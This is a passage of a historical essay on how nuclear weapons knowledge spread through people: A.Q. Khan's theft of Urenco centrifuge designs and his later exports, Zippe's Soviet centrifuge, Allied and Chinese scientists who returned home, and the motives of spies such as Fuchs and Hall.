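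Khan resigned by letter that month. FDO, which knew of the suspicions, replied with a testimonial that wished him luck in his career and "perhaps for the benefit of your country". According to the Ministerie van BZK, a lawyer who later represented FDO recalled that prosecutors looked into parts the company had sent to Pakistan at Khan's request while he was officially on holiday. *WOB*, a list of released documents compiled by the Dutch anti-arms-trade campaign Stop Wapenhandel, includes a summary of FDO's business with Pakistan.

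In mid-1977 Khan wrote to Veerman again and asked for photographs of state secrets. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. He later told the BVD that he had been advised to burn it because it would be dangerous for the company if the police got it. He kept the letter. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch national ombudsman concluded in 1986 that his dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the BVD, but decades later the authority that protects whistleblowers found it plausible that his reports had played a part.

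After Khan left, the Dutch government did not try to find out what he had taken. Albright says it also did not tell Britain or West Germany about the breach, although the treaty required it to. Khan could still travel to the Netherlands and visit suppliers. Senior American officials learned of his centrifuge project only in 1978.

### What the supplier list was worth

Pakistan's industry lacked the equipment, technicians and specialised metals to make centrifuge parts from the drawings. Khan himself wrote that building everything at home would have taken an enormous amount of time, and that he was sure the project would have ended very early.

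Urenco bought parts from a network of specialised European firms, and Khan had visited several of them for FDO. He knew which firm made which part, whom to ask for, and how Urenco described the part in its orders. He later called these contacts "an invaluable asset". The firms already had the right machines, and their workers had learned from early failures. By buying finished parts from them, Pakistan could do without some of the tacit knowledge needed to make them.

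The list had a drawback in that some of the parts had only one likely customer, so an order from anyone else looked strange. This was how Emerson and Metalimphy noticed something was wrong. But a company that recognised the order could still fill it. Albright thinks many suppliers were glad to help because the profits were high.

Steel tubes were one of the largest early purchases. Late in 1975 Khan asked a manager at Van Doorne's Transmissie, a Dutch firm that supplied UCN, whether it could make certain tubes for one of his "connections". The firm prepared a drawing from the details he gave, which came from classified UCN designs. The written proposal that followed got no reply, but Pakistan still became a customer. In 1980 a law student at Tilburg wrote in his university's newspaper that the firm had supplied Pakistan with 6,200 steel tubes in 1976. US Embassy The Hague's *The Khan Affair*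 (1980), a diplomatic cable about the article, notes that the Dutch government's own report had put the number at 6,500 without naming the supplier.

Van Doorne and the government disagreed about who was to blame. The company said the order had come through the Pakistani embassy in Bonn and that it had acted openly. Its manager called the tubes "very common" and said the company realised it needed an export licence only after customs officers at Amsterdam's airport sent back about 300 of them in September 1979. A spokesman for the economics ministry said the government had already told the company to stop, both orally and in writing. But another official at the ministry told the embassy that steel tubing did not generally require a licence. The government expected traders to recognise goods that might have a nuclear use and apply for a licence. This left the decision to a company that had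 a customer waiting, and made it hard to prove afterwards that the company had known what the tubes were for.

### When he decided to steal, and what he copied

Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited Khan soon after he joined FDO and had told him to stay for a few years to gather information. The 1979 Dutch inquiry considered it unlikely that the Pakistani government had planted him. Officials whose papers are in the British file saw no reason to think he was collecting information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974. Khan himself said he volunteered after India's test.

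Khan's questions to suppliers in 1974 suggest that he was gathering information before he met Bhutto that December. They do not prove that anyone had recruited him, since he had written to Bhutto in September and may have started preparing on his own. Butt also said that after the letter arrived, the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission asked him to check whether Khan was really doing the work he claimed, which would have been an odd request if Butt had already been running Khan as an agent. Khan most likely took the job for its own sake and decided in 1974, at about the time FDO sent him to Almelo, to use it for Pakistan.

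Khan and the Pakistani government later implied that he had stolen nothing and had developed Pakistan's centrifuges from general information. That is hard to reconcile with the Metalimphy order, whose details the company could trace to one UCN report. Albright concludes that Khan obtained detailed designs of two Dutch machines, the SNOR and the CNOR, and of a German one, the G2. Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P1, was a copy of the Dutch type, which was easier to build, and the P2 was a copy of the G2.

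Accounts differ on whether Khan took the technology of the 4M, the most advanced Dutch centrifuge of the time. The Dutch government said for years that he had taken only outdated technology. But the secret report of July 1979 concluded that he had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO and might have seen drawings of the 4M. An appendix listed work he had done on that machine, including translating reports from 1975 onwards and researching its metals. VPRO took this as proof that he had the 4M technology, and claimed that the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya were based on it.

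The appendix is good evidence that Khan knew a lot about the 4M. The claim about Iran and Libya is weaker. Lewis (2006), in *Slebos Bottom Bearing Preforms*, cites the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported that the P1 centrifuges in Iran derived from the older CNOR and SNOR. An earlier article by Hibbs was also the source for VPRO's claim about the 4M. Lewis adds that other reporters described the design as substantially modified, which makes it hard to tell where each feature came from. It is fairly safe to say that Pakistan built copies of the older machines, but not that Khan took away enough to build a 4M.

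### Lubbers and the CIA

In 2005 Lubbers, who had been prime minister from 1982 to 1994, told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in 1975 to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* (2005) also reports a claim that the Dutch authorities later dropped the prosecution for the same reason. Lubbers said he had felt at the time that Washington had the last word on the case.

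Albright doubts Lubbers's claim about 1975. The CIA's station chief in the Netherlands at the time categorically denied it. He said that he had never heard of Khan, that the BVD had not briefed him, and that he had too few people to follow someone around the clock. He added that he would have "loved" to have Khan as a target. Both he and Lubbers had reasons to protect their reputations, but Lubbers's claim is also hard to reconcile with his statement that he was not thinking about weapons in 1975. If the CIA had asked him to let a nuclear spy go, he would have had to think about them. His claim about the 1980s is easier to believe, since Albright accepts that by then the CIA was letting Khan operate to learn more.

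### The inquiry and the partners

The case became a public scandal in 1979. In June the British MP Leo Abse asked the government several questions about Khan, including whether Urenco supervised the security of work it sent to outside laboratories. According to Hansard (1979), the record of the British Parliament, the junior energy minister Norman Lamont replied that the Joint Committee had discussed the matter the week before, that the Dutch were investigating, and that Urenco would review its security, including its arrangements with subcontractors. He added that the three governments agreed on the rules together but each applied them in its own territory. Britain had therefore shared its secrets with a company in Amsterdam without direct control over whom the company hired.

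British ministers were restrained in public. In December another MP, Tam Dalyell, asked for a joint inquiry into security at Almelo. The home secretary, William Whitelaw, replied that Britain had raised the incident with its partners and that the Committee was keeping it under close review (Hansard, 1979). The energy secretary wrote to his Dutch counterpart in February 1980. On 29 February the Dutch government sent its report to parliament. Margaret Thatcher told the Commons that the Dutch government had said it deeply regretted what had happened (Hansard, 1980).

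A working group of Dutch officials had conducted the inquiry. In November 1979, the Tweede Kamer's intelligence committee objected that officials were looking for other officials' mistakes, and said the government should have appointed independent outsiders. It also questioned the division of responsibility between the economics ministry, which was in charge of protecting the centrifuge project, and the interior ministry, which answered for the quality of the BVD's vetting. A check could therefore be adequate for the job described on paper even though the man was doing a different one. Lubbers, one of the committee's four members, had joined it in January 1979, and his own decisions in 1975 were part of the case.

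Members of parliament did not get the full report. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch site on the history of nuclear power, the public version did not mention the 4M and gave little detail about what Khan might have taken. The ministries released the original only in December 2005, according to the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005). When parliament debated it the following month, one member said that it read like the script of a bad spy film in which everything that could go wrong had gone wrong (Tweede Kamer, *Affaire-Khan*, 2006).

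### A conviction that did not stand

In February 1981 Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal investigation of Khan. They also opened preliminary inquiries into FDO and Van Doorne. They did not issue a warrant for Khan's arrest because they had no prospect of getting him extradited.

On 14 November 1983, a court in Amsterdam sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. He won his appeal because of a procedural error, so the appeal did not settle whether he had taken the designs. Prosecutors could have started the case again but did not.

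The court's file on the case later disappeared. In 2005 Anita Leeser, the judge who had sentenced Khan, told Dutch television that she suspected the CIA was involved, as Dawn reported that September. The Dutch archives inspectorate investigated the loss the same year and concluded that the court had probably destroyed the file under its normal rules, but it could not rule out that someone had borrowed the file and never returned it. The judgment and a record of the hearing survive.

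### From Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan's designs spread a second time, from Pakistan's national program. Because he led the program, he had access to its machines and suppliers and no longer had to read other people's drawings after hours. No partner government had a treaty right to veto what left the country. In February 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1986 and 1993. Pakistan's rulers dismissed him and put him under house arrest. Kernenergie in Nederland points out that this helped the president, because neither the Americans nor international inspectors could question Khan.

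In the summer of 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found a large enrichment program in Iran that used Urenco's designs. That November, Iran admitted that it had received drawings and components from middlemen, some of them Pakistanis. In December, Libya gave up its weapons programs and showed inspectors two types of centrifuge equipment. Diplomats told reporters that the equipment clearly followed the designs of Urenco's Dutch and German partners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* in January 2004. Urenco said that it did no business with Iran, Libya or North Korea.

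The evidence on North Korea was thinner. American officials said that Pakistan had traded enrichment technology for North Korean missiles in the late 1990s. Pakistan's government denied transferring anything to Libya and said that any transfers to North Korea had ended before General Pervez Musharraf took power in October 1999. It conceded only that people seeking money might have sold technology to Iran. The government's statements do not establish how much of the trade was Khan's private business and how much the state knew about or approved.

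The trade probably lasted longer than Khan admitted. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and Khan's friend since they were students at Delft, became one of the main suppliers to Pakistan's program. In 2001 he shipped 10,000 unfinished bearings to a Pakistani institute. Hibbs's intelligence sources said the bearings matched the Dutch CNOR centrifuge, which Pakistan had abandoned by about 1985. Lewis therefore infers that the buyer meant to send them on, probably to Libya or Iran.

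A Dutch court acquitted Slebos over the bearings but convicted him of other illegal exports to Pakistan. He apparently did not dispute that he had sent the bearings, but the government had failed to tell him promptly that he needed to stop. According to Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted*, the authorities had pursued him only after Germany and the United States asked them to in 2001, although he already had a record of illicit nuclear trade with Pakistan.

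## Scientists who went home lawfully with the knowledge in memory

Some of the designs Khan took were based on work that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, had done in Soviet captivity. After the Soviets released him, Zippe showed American and German engineers what he remembered. He had stolen nothing. Other scientists went home from the Manhattan Project to Britain and France, and from a Soviet-bloc physics institute to China. Nobody prosecuted any of them for it, and all three countries later tested a bomb.

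### Zippe and the Soviet centrifuge

Zippe had a degree from the Radium Institute in Vienna and spent the war on radar and aircraft research for Germany. Soviet forces captured him and held him first near Stalingrad and then at Krasnogorsk. According to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), he arrived in the summer of 1946 at a research institute in Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, where the German physicist Max Steenbeck was looking for new ways to separate uranium. Steenbeck, a former Siemens director, had got out of a prison camp by writing to the Soviet secret police about his scientific background. He put Zippe in charge of experiments. The group was a shared program, with 60 to 100 German and Russian members at its largest, although some of them had little choice about joining.

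The Americans had already tried centrifuges and failed. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012) summarizes research by R. Scott Kemp of Princeton on why they failed. The Manhattan Project gave all its centrifuge work to Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia. In 1941 it allotted him nearly four times as much money as it gave to gaseous diffusion, the method it finally used. But Beams could not make his machines reliable, and the project dropped them in 1944.

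The trouble was mostly mechanical. No cylinder is perfectly even, so its centre of mass lies slightly to one side of its geometric centre. If stiff bearings force it to turn around the geometric centre, it shakes, and at very high speed the shaking can wreck it. Steenbeck proposed three changes, which Zippe put into practice:

- The cylinder stood on the tip of a needle, like a toy top, so there was almost no friction underneath it.
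- Loose bearings let it shift slightly and settle into spinning around its own centre of mass.
- Electromagnetic fields turned it, much as they turn the shaft of an electric motor.

Kemp concludes that these changes solved essentially all the mechanical problems of the wartime machines. The changes needed no special materials, and engineers had invented most of the solutions around 1900. Beams could have built such a centrifuge during the war if he had thought of it. The design was therefore unusually easy to carry in memory, because Zippe mainly had to remember which approach worked. For the same reason, someone else might have found it without him.

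### What Zippe took west

Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956 without notes. Wellerstein writes that Zippe and his colleagues had persuaded the Soviets to release them early, and even to pay them, in return for help selling centrifuge technology in Europe. This is a little hard to reconcile with Soviet caution towards other departing Germans. The CIA found that the first group had to spend about two and a half years away from secret work before going home. Perhaps Soviet officials no longer thought the centrifuge worth protecting from the West, or did not realize how far ahead they were.

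American intelligence already had Zippe's name. A returning prisoner called Kaiblinger, probably a machinist, had described the Sukhumi institute, and a CIA report of June 1955 listed Zippe among its scientists. Kaiblinger had seen little progress and repeated a colleague's view that industry would never use the centrifuge. But early in 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) brought Zippe to Washington, where he gave a full briefing, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). His machine was far simpler than anything under development in the United States or Germany. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Zippe realized this only when he attended a conference that year, and he then patented the design.

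In 1958 the AEC recruited Zippe to rebuild the centrifuge at the University of Virginia, where Beams still worked. By watching him build and run centrifuges for two years, the Americans could test his claims and pick up some of the tacit knowledge that a description in a briefing could not convey. The two men shared their results with the AEC, the West German atomic ministry and Degussa, the German company that employed Zippe.

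The work in Virginia was unclassified, and anyone who asked could get Zippe's progress reports, which included photographs and diagrams. Within about three years of his release, some of the knowledge he had carried out of the Soviet Union in memory was therefore available in written English. A small team at Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, later built its own machines from the Soviet design.

By early 1960 Algie Wells, who ran the AEC's international division, thought that 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop centrifuges, and that American secrecy would achieve little if the Germans kept working in the open. According to Burr (2015), the AEC's chairman, John McCone, doubted that the technology could be brought back under control but considered it "worth trying". In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands informally agreed to classify further work.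 British experts pointed out that enough information was already public to build centrifuges that were inefficient but could still make bomb material. The Germans feared that secrecy would make their neighbours suspect a weapons program, and asked for the talks to stay confidential, but the story leaked to a trade publication and reached the front page of the New York Times in October 1960.

*Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) finds that the United States, which had Zippe first, led the world in centrifuge performance over the next 25 years but never turned its machines into a business. Zippe's knowledge had more effect in West Germany, where he had gone back to Degussa's line of work. In 1964 the West German government set up a company at Jülich to develop a centrifuge for industry. The company was a forerunner of Uranit, the German partner in Urenco.

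In 1952, while still in the Soviet Union, Zippe's team also learned to join several short cylinders into a longer, more productive one, and Zippe later developed the idea further. The German G2, the model for Pakistan's P2, was a two-part machine of this kind. A veteran of the program told Nuclear Engineering International that Khan got to see its design because UCN was "in a hurry" to set it up in the Netherlands. Zippe's influence on the Dutch machines, and through them on Pakistan's P1, is harder to trace because the Dutch had their own centrifuge program in the 1950s.

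### The British return from Los Alamos

The British at Los Alamos had been guests, and nobody disputed their right to go home. Otto Frisch, like Fuchs, took a post at Harwell. Rudolf Peierls went back to his chair in Birmingham and advised Harwell. William Penney, who became the most important of them for the British bomb, had gone to America as a specialist on ocean waves, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. He spent most of 1944 and 1945 at Los Alamos studying blast effects, and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane. In early 1946 he took charge of the British government's armaments research.

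Britain did not decide to build a bomb until January 1947, when Attlee and a handful of ministers agreed to it in secret. Penney learned in May that he would lead the work. By then a 1946 American law had cut the British off from Los Alamos.

They had to write down what they knew while they still remembered it. Penney wrote a description of the plutonium bomb, and James Tuck, another member of the team, compiled notes that became known as "Tuck's Bible". By all accounts Tuck's notes were far more detailed, unsurprisingly, since he had worked directly on the implosion system and Penney had not. Each man could best record the part of the bomb he had worked on, so Britain gained more from a group who had worked in different parts of the laboratory than it would have from any one of them. The notes have never become public, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were or how many mistakes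 they contained.

In June 1947 Penney lectured to about thirty scientists and engineers in the library at Woolwich Arsenal on how an atomic bomb works. Most of them had never been to Los Alamos. This was probably the most efficient way to use a returning scientist, because he could answer questions and warn people off approaches he had seen fail. But the group still had to make and test every component themselves.

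The Los Alamos team knew little about producing plutonium, so Britain relied on people who had worked in the joint laboratory at Montreal and at Chalk River. John Cockcroft, who had run the laboratory since 1944, became the first director of Harwell. Robert Spence, a chemist who had also been in Canada, led the work on a process to extract plutonium from reactor fuel. Two large reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, started up in 1950 and 1951 and produced the plutonium.

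Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952, a little under six years after the ministers' decision. The bomb exploded in the hull of an old frigate, HMS Plym, off the Monte Bello Islands in Western Australia. Penney's team had built an implosion bomb, and Penney had known before they started that the method would work.

### The French at Montreal

Going home was more awkward for the French scientists in Canada. Lew Kowarski and Hans von Halban had worked in Paris with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group was among the first to show that a chain reaction in uranium might be possible. In June 1940, as France fell, they escaped to England with most of the world's heavy water, a rare form of water useful in reactors. They also brought knowledge that Britain lacked, and the British took them into their project. At the end of 1942 Halban went to Montreal to set up the joint laboratory. Several other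 Frenchmen joined it, including the physicist Pierre Auger and the chemists Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt.

Goldschmidt had been an assistant to Marie Curie, and before going to Montreal he spent several months of 1942 in Chicago with Glenn Seaborg, whose team was working out the chemistry of plutonium. Later, when full cooperation resumed, the Americans sent Montreal some irradiated uranium but would not explain how they extracted the plutonium, so Goldschmidt and his colleagues had to develop their own method. That work gave him the experience that a new plutonium program would need, and he might have understood the process less well if the Americans had shared their method.

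The French scientists had accepted British secrecy rules, which still bound them after they left. They were not to publish what they had learned or pass on secret papers. But they also felt obliged to France, and the two duties soon conflicted. In July 1944 General Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French, visited Ottawa. Auger, Guéron and Goldschmidt arranged a private meeting of a few minutes, in which he learned that the Americans were building an atomic bomb. This was plainly a breach of secrecy, though it involved little technical detail. The future head of the French government now knew about the bomb, and knew that he had people who understood part of it.

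In November 1944 Halban travelled to newly liberated Paris, with British approval, and talked to Joliot-Curie about the work in Canada. General Groves was furious when he found out, because the Quebec Agreement required American consent for such a disclosure and Joliot-Curie was a communist. The British replied that they had their own obligations. Before the Quebec Agreement, they had made a patent arrangement with Halban and Kowarski that left France with some claim on the results, and they had not told Washington about it. They also worried that Joliot-Curie would turn to the Soviet Union if the Allies shut France out entirely.

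Both sides had a reasonable case. Groves could argue that France had contributed nothing to the American plants and that he had never agreed to share anything with it. The French could argue that the project had started partly from their discoveries and that they had never sold their right to work in their own country. Halban lost his place in the project over the affair. The others went home in the year or so after the war. Groves could keep documents from them, but they were citizens of an allied country and no one wanted to prosecute them.

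De Gaulle founded the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, in October 1945, with Joliot-Curie as its scientific head. It immediately gave the Montreal veterans senior posts. Kowarski, who had just led the construction of the small heavy-water reactor at Chalk River, directed the building of a similar one, Zoé, at Châtillon outside Paris. The reactor started up in December 1948. Goldschmidt's chemists extracted the first few milligrams of French plutonium from its used fuel in November 1949. The CEA later based its large plutonium plant at Marcoule on related chemistry.

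None of this amounted to a weapon design. No French scientist had worked at Los Alamos, and the CEA's first tasks were civil. Kowarski moved to CERN in the 1950s and took no part in building the bomb. France first tested one in February 1960, more than eleven years after Zoé started, and other people had designed it. The Montreal group gave France a quick start on reactors and plutonium. French governments later used that start for weapons, as Groves had feared, but most of the delay came from their slow decisions and from problems that no one from Montreal could have solved.

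### The Chinese physicists at Dubna

In March 1956 the Soviet Union and ten other communist countries founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. It was an open scientific institute, rather like CERN, where scientists used large accelerators to study particles and atomic nuclei. China paid about a fifth of the budget and sent more than a hundred people over the years.

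The most senior was Wang Ganchang, who arrived in 1956 at 49. Before the war he had earned his doctorate in Berlin under Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of fission. At Dubna he led the group that found a new antiparticle, the anti-sigma-minus hyperon, and became a deputy director of the institute. Zhou Guangzhao, a theorist more than twenty years younger, came in 1957 and made his name there in particle physics.

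At that time China expected direct Soviet help with weapons. In October 1957 the Soviet government had agreed to supply a sample atomic bomb and technical data, and it was also helping to build a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou. In June 1959 Moscow wrote that it would not send the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its experts from China. The Chinese program now needed its own physicists. Wang returned at the end of 1960, and a few months later officials asked him to work on the bomb. He agreed, took a false name and spent most of the next two decades out of public view. He directed experiments with explosives for the implosion system. Zhou came back in 1961 and joined the theorists calculating how the bomb would behave.

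Neither man had learned to do this at Dubna. Particle physicists learn to design experiments, build detectors, handle very large calculations and judge whether a surprising result is an error. This general training can be decisive for a weapons program without being secret. A weapons secret is more specific, such as the arrangement of a bomb's parts or a measurement its designers need.

Chinese theorists had calculated a quantity that mattered for the bomb, and their result disagreed with a figure a Soviet adviser had mentioned. They did the calculation nine times in all and could not make the two agree. Zhou's first contribution was to show that the Soviet figure was impossible, using a general physical argument and not a better number from Dubna, and the group moved on. The adviser's figure was the only leaked information involved, and it had delayed the Chinese by months.

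Civil and military people at Dubna were not completely separate. The institute had grown out of two Soviet laboratories, one of which began under the atomic weapons program. Oleynikov mentions Heinz Pose, a German physicist who had run a reactor laboratory for the Soviet atomic project. Pose moved in 1955 to the laboratory at Dubna that became part of the institute and worked there until 1959, so he overlapped with Wang and Zhou. The Chinese quite possibly heard useful things in conversation, but there is no good evidence that they brought home weapons designs, and the history can be explained without such a leak.

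China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The uranium came from Lanzhou, where the Soviet Union had officially contributed a great deal. Several of the bomb's leading designers had never worked at Dubna. Deng Jiaxian had studied at Purdue, and Peng Huanwu at Edinburgh under Max Born, who had also taught Fuchs. Wang was already an accomplished physicist in 1956 and would presumably have been useful to the program without ever leaving China. Of the four cases, Dubna is the one where it is hardest to say that the shared program made a difference.

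### What the four cases have in common

Most of these carriers were senior. Zippe ran his group's experiments, Kowarski led the construction of a reactor, Goldschmidt was in charge of chemists and Wang helped run an institute. People in such jobs see how one part of the work affects another, and they hear about failed attempts. Kaiblinger, a technician at Sukhumi, could report that Steenbeck was building a centrifuge, but he could not have rebuilt it. Zhou is a partial exception because he was still in his early thirties when he went home, though he was already an established theorist.

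They had also stayed a long time. The Soviets held Zippe for ten years, although he did not spend all of them on centrifuges. Goldschmidt, Wang and Zhou each stayed between three and five years. The British stayed the shortest time, often under two years, but there were 19 of them, and together they had seen most of the work on the bomb itself.

The third condition was an employer that wanted what they knew. Penney, Goldschmidt and Wang came home to government programs that could give them staff, money and authority. Zippe's country had no use for a centrifuge, so he worked for a German company and for the AEC. Steenbeck, who had thought of the improvements, went to East Germany, which never built a bomb.

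Historians mostly write about the scientists whose knowledge ended up in a weapon, so people like Steenbeck are easy to overlook. Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and several other countries also sent physicists to Dubna, who returned with much the same training as Zhou. Of the ten countries that founded the institute with the Soviet Union, only China and, in 2006, North Korea went on to test a bomb. Canada, which did not depend on returning scientists, kept the laboratory, many of the staff and a working reactor, but decided not to build a bomb.

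## Why they did it

The scientists who went home lawfully did so because their work abroad had ended and their own governments offered them jobs. People who handed over secrets risked prison, and in the United States a few risked execution, so they needed a stronger reason. Most of the evidence about their reasons comes from their own statements, often made to someone they wanted to please.

### The two accounts Fuchs gave

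In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs explained his spying to William Skardon of MI5 as a matter of conscience. His father, a pastor, had taught him to follow his own. At university Fuchs was first a social democrat, but he joined the Communist Party because he thought the social democrats had failed to stand up to Hitler. In the party he learned to put discipline ahead of personal decency. When he found out what the British project was for, he decided to tell Russia about it, because he believed Russia was building a new world.

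He also tried to explain how he had deceived people he liked, though the explanation did not impress the judge. He had kept his Communist and democratic loyalties "in two separate compartments", according to Time's *East Germany Return of the Traitor*. He called the process "controlled schizophrenia", meaning a divided mind rather than the illness. In one half he was the friendly colleague he wanted to be, and that friendliness seems to have been sincere. At Los Alamos he often lent his car to the physicist Richard Feynman, who used it to visit his sick wife, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Spy Who Changed the World*.

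Fuchs presented the spying as something he had outgrown. In the extract The National Archives has published, he says most of the English people he knew before he joined the bomb project were left-wing, but that at Harwell he met others with "a deep rooted firmness" that let them live decently. He had a motive for saying this, because he apparently thought he could keep his job if he confessed, and Harwell was more likely to keep a man who had changed his mind. His account of how he began is easier to believe, because it could only hurt him.

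Fuchs gave a different account ten years later, when two KGB officers took him to the Peking restaurant in Moscow on 28 May 1960 and asked why he had confessed. The conversation is recorded in *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*, notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, made from the agency's files between 1993 and 1996. By 1960 Fuchs was deputy director of an East German research institute and a member of the ruling party. He said that in the late 1940s he had come to think the Soviet Union was violating democratic principles and treating its East European allies unjustly, so helping it had been a mistake. He now blamed these doubts on "bourgeois propaganda" and a lack of truthful information. He told the officers that their good opinion of his work gave him more satisfaction than "any decoration".

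Fuchs also claimed to have told the British about everything except the material on the hydrogen bomb. Yet Senator McMahon, who read the confession in March 1950, said it did cover the hydrogen bomb. McMahon may have made too much of a passing reference, but Fuchs had an obvious reason to tell the KGB that he had protected its most valuable secret.

In both accounts, Fuchs said that he started spying because he believed in the Soviet cause and that he lost some of that belief after the war. This is probably true, since he told it to both sides. But he described the loss as wisdom to one side and as weakness to the other, each time giving the answer his listeners would have preferred.

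### Ted Hall and the fear of a monopoly

Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old American physicist at Los Alamos when he offered his help to the Soviet Union. He had belonged to the Young Communist League but had lost enthusiasm for it because of what he called the narrow-mindedness of its leaders. While on leave in New York in October 1944, he first went to the office of a Soviet film distributor, whose director sent him to Sergei Kurnakov, a military writer for a Russian-language newspaper who also worked with Soviet intelligence.

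Hall and Kurnakov talked about general subjects for almost an hour, until Hall started biting his nails. Kurnakov then asked him why he thought he should reveal American secrets to the Soviet Union. Hall replied that it was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". He said nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, so the Soviet Union ought to know about it and keep up with progress. Otherwise, he said, it might face blackmail at a peace conference.

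Hall made two separate arguments. One depends on the Soviet government being trustworthy. The other is about the balance of power, and someone could accept it while thinking badly of both sides.

Hall's exact words are uncertain because they reached print through Kurnakov's report, Vassiliev's notes and a translator. The web page *Alexander Vassiliev* warns that Vassiliev often copied only an extract or a summary, and that the English version contains mistranslations. The page is on a website that defends Alger Hiss, an American official whom the notes identify as a Soviet source, so its publishers have a stake in discrediting the notes, but the warning is reasonable. Hall's later statements confirm the general argument about a monopoly but do not mention trusting the Soviet Union.

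In the 1990s, after the decrypted Venona cables exposed him, Hall wrote two statements for reporters preparing a book about him. He said that in 1944 he had worried about an American monopoly "if there should be a postwar depression", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. He had expected "a very limited contact", just enough to tell the Soviets that the project existed. He did not admit to any specific act of spying. In a passage written in 1995, he responded to the charge that he had changed history. He suggested that the United States might otherwise have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s, and said that if he had helped prevent that, he accepted the charge. He added that this was purely hypothetical.

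The "limited contact" is hard to believe, because Hall's actions look like the start of a long arrangement. According to Vassiliev, Hall brought Kurnakov a written report and a list of the physicists involved. He offered to arrange further meetings to report on the experiments, and to find out how the bomb was built, although that was not his division's work. When Kurnakov was slow to introduce him to a Soviet official, Hall sent his friend Saville Sax to the consulate with a copy of the report.

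Hall's argument about monopoly deserves a more serious answer. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after the war, and it did not use them again, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. But for most of that time it had only a few dozen bombs, which weakens this as evidence of restraint. Some prominent people in the West talked about attacking the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb. Hall could argue that a longer monopoly, with hundreds of bombs, would have made an attack more tempting.

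His Chinese example is less convincing. Chinese troops fought American ones in Korea from late 1950, and President Truman said publicly that he was considering the bomb. He never used it, although the United States could have done so at fairly low risk to its own territory. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb by then, but it had very few and no good way of delivering them to American cities. Fear of a wider war in Europe probably helped to restrain Truman.

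Breaking the monopoly may also have helped bring about the Korean War. Stalin had at first refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, and some historians think the new Soviet bomb was part of the reason. The communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea also influenced him. If the bomb did affect his decision, Hall and Fuchs made a war more likely, although they had been trying to prevent one. Soviet scientists would have ended the monopoly on their own a few years later, so any good or harm from ending it early was limited to those years.

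Worrying about a nuclear arms race was respectable. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of preventing one. They had the authority to decide, and they refused. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, had no such authority but passed information about the bomb to the Soviets anyway. He later conceded that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state, but said of his younger self that, in essence, "that brash youth had the right end of the stick".

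Many of Fuchs's colleagues shared part of his view. In the autumn of 1945 he gave his courier a memorandum from an association of Los Alamos scientists that called for international control of atomic energy and proposed telling other countries how to make the bomb. Fuchs guessed that 95 per cent of the technical staff agreed with it, and most of the leading scientists had signed it. Almost all of its supporters argued for this openly and only a handful passed secrets, so a security officer who screened for the opinion would have flagged much of the laboratory.

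### Khan's country and Khan's career

Abdul Qadeer Khan was studying in Belgium in December 1971, when Pakistan lost a war with India. East Pakistan became Bangladesh, and India took some 90,000 prisoners. Khan, who had left India for Pakistan at sixteen, later described the surrender as a humiliation that stayed with him. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, and four months later he wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He had reason to expect Bhutto would listen, because Bhutto had already started a weapons program and had said in the 1960s that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass to get one of their own.

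Khan also appealed to fairness. In 1979 he wrote to the German magazine Der Spiegel to complain of the "bloody holier-than-thou attitudes" of the Americans and the British, who, he said, had stockpiles of nuclear weapons but objected to Pakistan's small program. Many other Pakistanis would have agreed.

Khan most likely decided to steal only after India's test, so the dates support national loyalty as his first motive, but they also fit ambition. He was a capable metallurgist in a junior post in Amsterdam. In Pakistan he soon quarrelled with the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1976 Bhutto gave him his own organization. In 1981 the country's military ruler named the laboratory after him. Khan encouraged the press to call him the father of the Pakistani bomb, although the Commission did much of the work on the weapon itself. As long as serving Pakistan also made him famous, nobody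 could tell from his conduct which mattered more to him.

Khan's exports are better evidence of his motives, because a Libyan bomb would have done nothing obvious to protect Pakistan from India. Investigators estimated that the Libyan business was worth up to about $100 million to the whole network. Khan came to own several houses, far more than his salary could have paid for. In his televised confession of 2004, he said he had acted "in good faith" but made errors of judgement. A few years later he said the government had pressed him to confess. His defenders have suggested that he wanted to help other Muslim countries or to divert Western pressure from Pakistan to other countries, but the first motive cannot explain his dealings with North Korea.

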